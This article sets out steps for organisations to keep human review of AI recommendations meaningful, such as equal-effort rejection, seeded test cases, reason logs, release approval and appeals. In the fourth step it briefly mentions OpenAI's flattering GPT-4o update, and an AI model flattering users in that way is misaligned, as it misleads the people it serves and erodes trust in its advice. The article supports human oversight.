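| 1. Make disagreeing as easy as agreeing | Indirect evidence from research on defaults |
| 2. Mix known errors and correct cases into the queue | Reasoned |
| 3. Log reasons and read them | Direct evidence that it finds faulty rules |
| 4. Decide who may approve a model change | Reasoned |
| 5. Test before release | Evidence from failures that tests missed |
| 6. Tell users what their correction changed | Reasoned, with evidence against pretending |
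| 7. Allow appeal | Evidence about people's preferences and feelings, but not about accuracy |

The first step starts with counting the clicks needed to approve or reject a recommendation. On ot.gr, Matthaios Mantzios, a user-experience consultant who helps draft European standards for the AI Act, describes a common design in which approving takes one click, while rejecting opens a second screen where the reviewer has to choose a reason, explain her disagreement and sometimes send the case to someone else. Few teams intend to discourage rejection, but the product team wants fewer steps, managers want speed and the compliance department wants a record of every rejection. Together, these reasonable requests make approving easier than rejecting.

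The fix is to make approving and rejecting take the same number of clicks. If the organisation needs written reasons, it can ask for them after a random sample of both. It also has to give reviewers enough time, since 60 cases an hour leaves only a minute for each. Infor.pl warns that people may stop disagreeing with the AI if doing so hurts their performance ratings or brings constant questions from managers. Penda's ranking of clinicians by unresolved red alerts carries this risk. Equalising the clicks should help, because defaults and small amounts of effort can change what people choose, but that doesn't establish that reviewers would catch more errors.

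The second step measures whether reviewers catch the system's errors. The organisation adds cases with known answers to their queue, some with wrong recommendations and some with right ones, and decides in advance how many errors reviewers should catch. Mantzios points out that the cases with right recommendations are essential, because without them a reviewer who rejected everything would look perfect.

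Suppose the test contains 40 wrong recommendations and 40 right ones. Anna rejects 32 of the wrong ones and 4 of the right ones, while Ben rejects 36 and 28. If 5% of the system's recommendations in real use are wrong, then in 1,000 cases Anna would catch 40 of the 50 errors and reject 95 good recommendations. Ben would catch 45 errors and reject 665 good recommendations. With only 40 wrong recommendations in the test, Anna's 80% catch rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the test is better for finding serious problems than for ranking staff.

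The test cases must never affect a real person. Old cases with known outcomes are safest, and the software should block any action on them. Errors should be about as rare in the test as in normal work, or reviewers may become more alert and do better than they normally would. If reviewers miss too many errors, Mantzios recommends checking the screen's design before ordering more training, because the design may have encouraged them to approve.

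For the third step, a short menu of reasons should include those designers most need to know about, such as "wrong for this patient", "missing or outdated data" and "right advice, wrong time". A comment box can collect other reasons. These comments are worth reading because, at Partners HealthCare, frustrated ones helped staff find faulty rules. The log should also record the model version and whether the person answered before seeing its advice. Keeping logs for six months may satisfy the AI Act, but a company that retrains its model once a year will need to keep them longer, as far as privacy law allows.

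A small group, including someone who does the work every day and someone who understands the data, could decide which corrections should change the system. The decision shouldn't rest with a manager whose bonus depends on how often users accept the advice. The group should be able to block a release, and it should decide in advance which test results would lead it to do so. This power might have stopped OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, though a majority could still have outvoted the expert testers who had doubts about it.

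Small repairs need a quicker review than retraining does. For example, a technician can correct a rule that misreads laboratory results, and a colleague can check the correction. Retraining a model on thousands of overrides needs a full review because it can also change advice that nobody complained about.

Before release, testers should try the new model on cases with reliable answers that the old model didn't influence. They should compare the two versions both alone and with people using them, and count how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice. Average scores can hide harm to a small group of users, as they did with Williams and colleagues' model. The organisation should therefore test the model on the groups it could harm most, release it to a few users first and keep the old version ready to restore.

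After the release, users should find out what happened to their corrections. A doctor who complained about a potassium warning might get a message explaining that the rule misread damaged samples and that staff have fixed it. If the reviewers kept the rule, the message should explain why. These messages give people a reason to keep reporting problems and a chance to object if the designers misunderstood them, but they may also make people trust the system too much. Gomez and colleagues' bird experiment is a reason not to thank people for corrections that nobody has read.

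The last step is to let people appeal decisions that affect them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues asked people to imagine applying for a loan. In their first experiment, 295 participants chose between a bank where a human checks the decision before the applicant hears it and one where a human reviews it only on appeal. Distrust of algorithms led people to prefer the check beforehand. In a second experiment, with 974 participants, the researchers explained that a human check can also turn a favourable decision into an unfavourable one. The explanation moved people slightly towards the appeal option when an algorithm made the first decision.

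The warning about human checks is true, but it steers applicants towards the arrangement that is cheaper for the bank. The experiments measured only what people preferred in an imaginary case, so they can't show which arrangement leads to better decisions. An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision and can change it. Preferably, that person should form their own view before seeing the system's score.

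Xia and colleagues suggest that appeals could also help the algorithm learn, but the corrections would be one-sided. Suppose a lender's model rejects 200 good applicants and approves 200 bad ones. If a quarter of the good applicants it rejected appeal and win, the lender gets 50 corrections, all in favour of approval, because applicants don't appeal when they are approved. A model retrained on these corrections alone would become more lenient, even though its original mistakes were evenly balanced. To avoid this, the lender should also review a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.
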